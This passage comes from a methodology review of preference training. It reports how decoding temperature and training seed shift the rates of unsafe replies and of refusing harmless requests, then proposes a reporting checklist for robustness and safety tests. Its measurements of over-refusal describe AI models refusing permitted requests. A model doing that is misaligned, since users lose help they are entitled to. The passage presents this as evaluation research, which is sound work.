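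Other studies differ on the direction of the temperature effect. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports more unsafe replies at higher temperatures, with a marked rise above 0.8 on one benchmark. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports higher average rates of unsafe replies at 0.7 than at 0 for a Llama model, but no clear difference for a Mistral model. A tester therefore can't assume one temperature is the worst case for every model.

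Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned each model five times on ordinary instruction data, changing only the training seed, and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% with one seed and 82% with another. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three safety-training recipes. Between seeds, the rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 percentage points, but the rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8.

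Neither study used PPO or DPO, and Larsen tested finished models from different developers, so the results don't show which algorithm makes refusals more consistent. They do show that safety tests on one trained model can't establish that a recipe is safe. A developer releasing a single model needs to test that model thoroughly, but to support a claim about the recipe, the developer also needs to test models trained with other seeds.

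### A reporting checklist

Reports often leave out what readers need to judge robustness. When Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, none reported everything they recommend. This checklist adapts the idea to preference training:

| What to report | Full test, per recipe | Low-cost version |
|---|---|---|
| Search | ranges, method of drawing, 12 random configurations | the default and four configurations around it |
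| Budget | runs and GPU-hours, including pilots | the same |
| Seeds | three new seeds for the default and the three best configurations | two more seeds for the default |
| Failed runs | number, cause and the score given to them | the same |
| Distribution | every score, share below the SFT model, expected best score by budget | every score, share below the SFT model |
| Reuse | loss on a second model or data set, and Φ | state that it was not tested |
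| Training samples | rollout temperature and truncation, or how the preference pairs were sampled | the same |
| Decoding | four temperatures, with truncation and length limit | temperature 0 and the highest that users can select |
| Judging | judge, its temperature, fixed comparison replies, 500 prompts | the same, with 200 prompts |
| Safety | unsafe replies, refusals of harmless requests and consistency, at every temperature and for several training seeds | 100 harmful requests with five replies each, at both temperatures |
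| Uncertainty | intervals for averages and failure rates | the same |

The low-compute version takes seven training runs. For DPO, the four extra configurations could pair a learning rate of one-third or three times the default with a β of one-third or three times its default. These include the riskiest combination, a high learning rate with a low β, which changing one setting at a time would miss. For PPO, the KL coefficient can replace β. These configurations aren't random draws, so the formula for the expected best score doesn't apply to them.

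Stopping the four extra runs at 30% of their length would reduce the total compute to about 4.2 full runs, but would miss any collapse that comes later. With 200 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse at high temperature but too large to detect a two-point difference between recipes. If the replies are independent and none of the 500 replies to harmful requests at one temperature is unsafe, the failure rate on those requests is probably below 0.6%.

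A team that has already run a random search can compute the distribution of scores and the expected best score from its logs, without new training. Mahadik and colleagues have released the scores of their DPO runs at intermediate and final checkpoints, so others can test a rule for choosing configurations on those scores before using their own compute.
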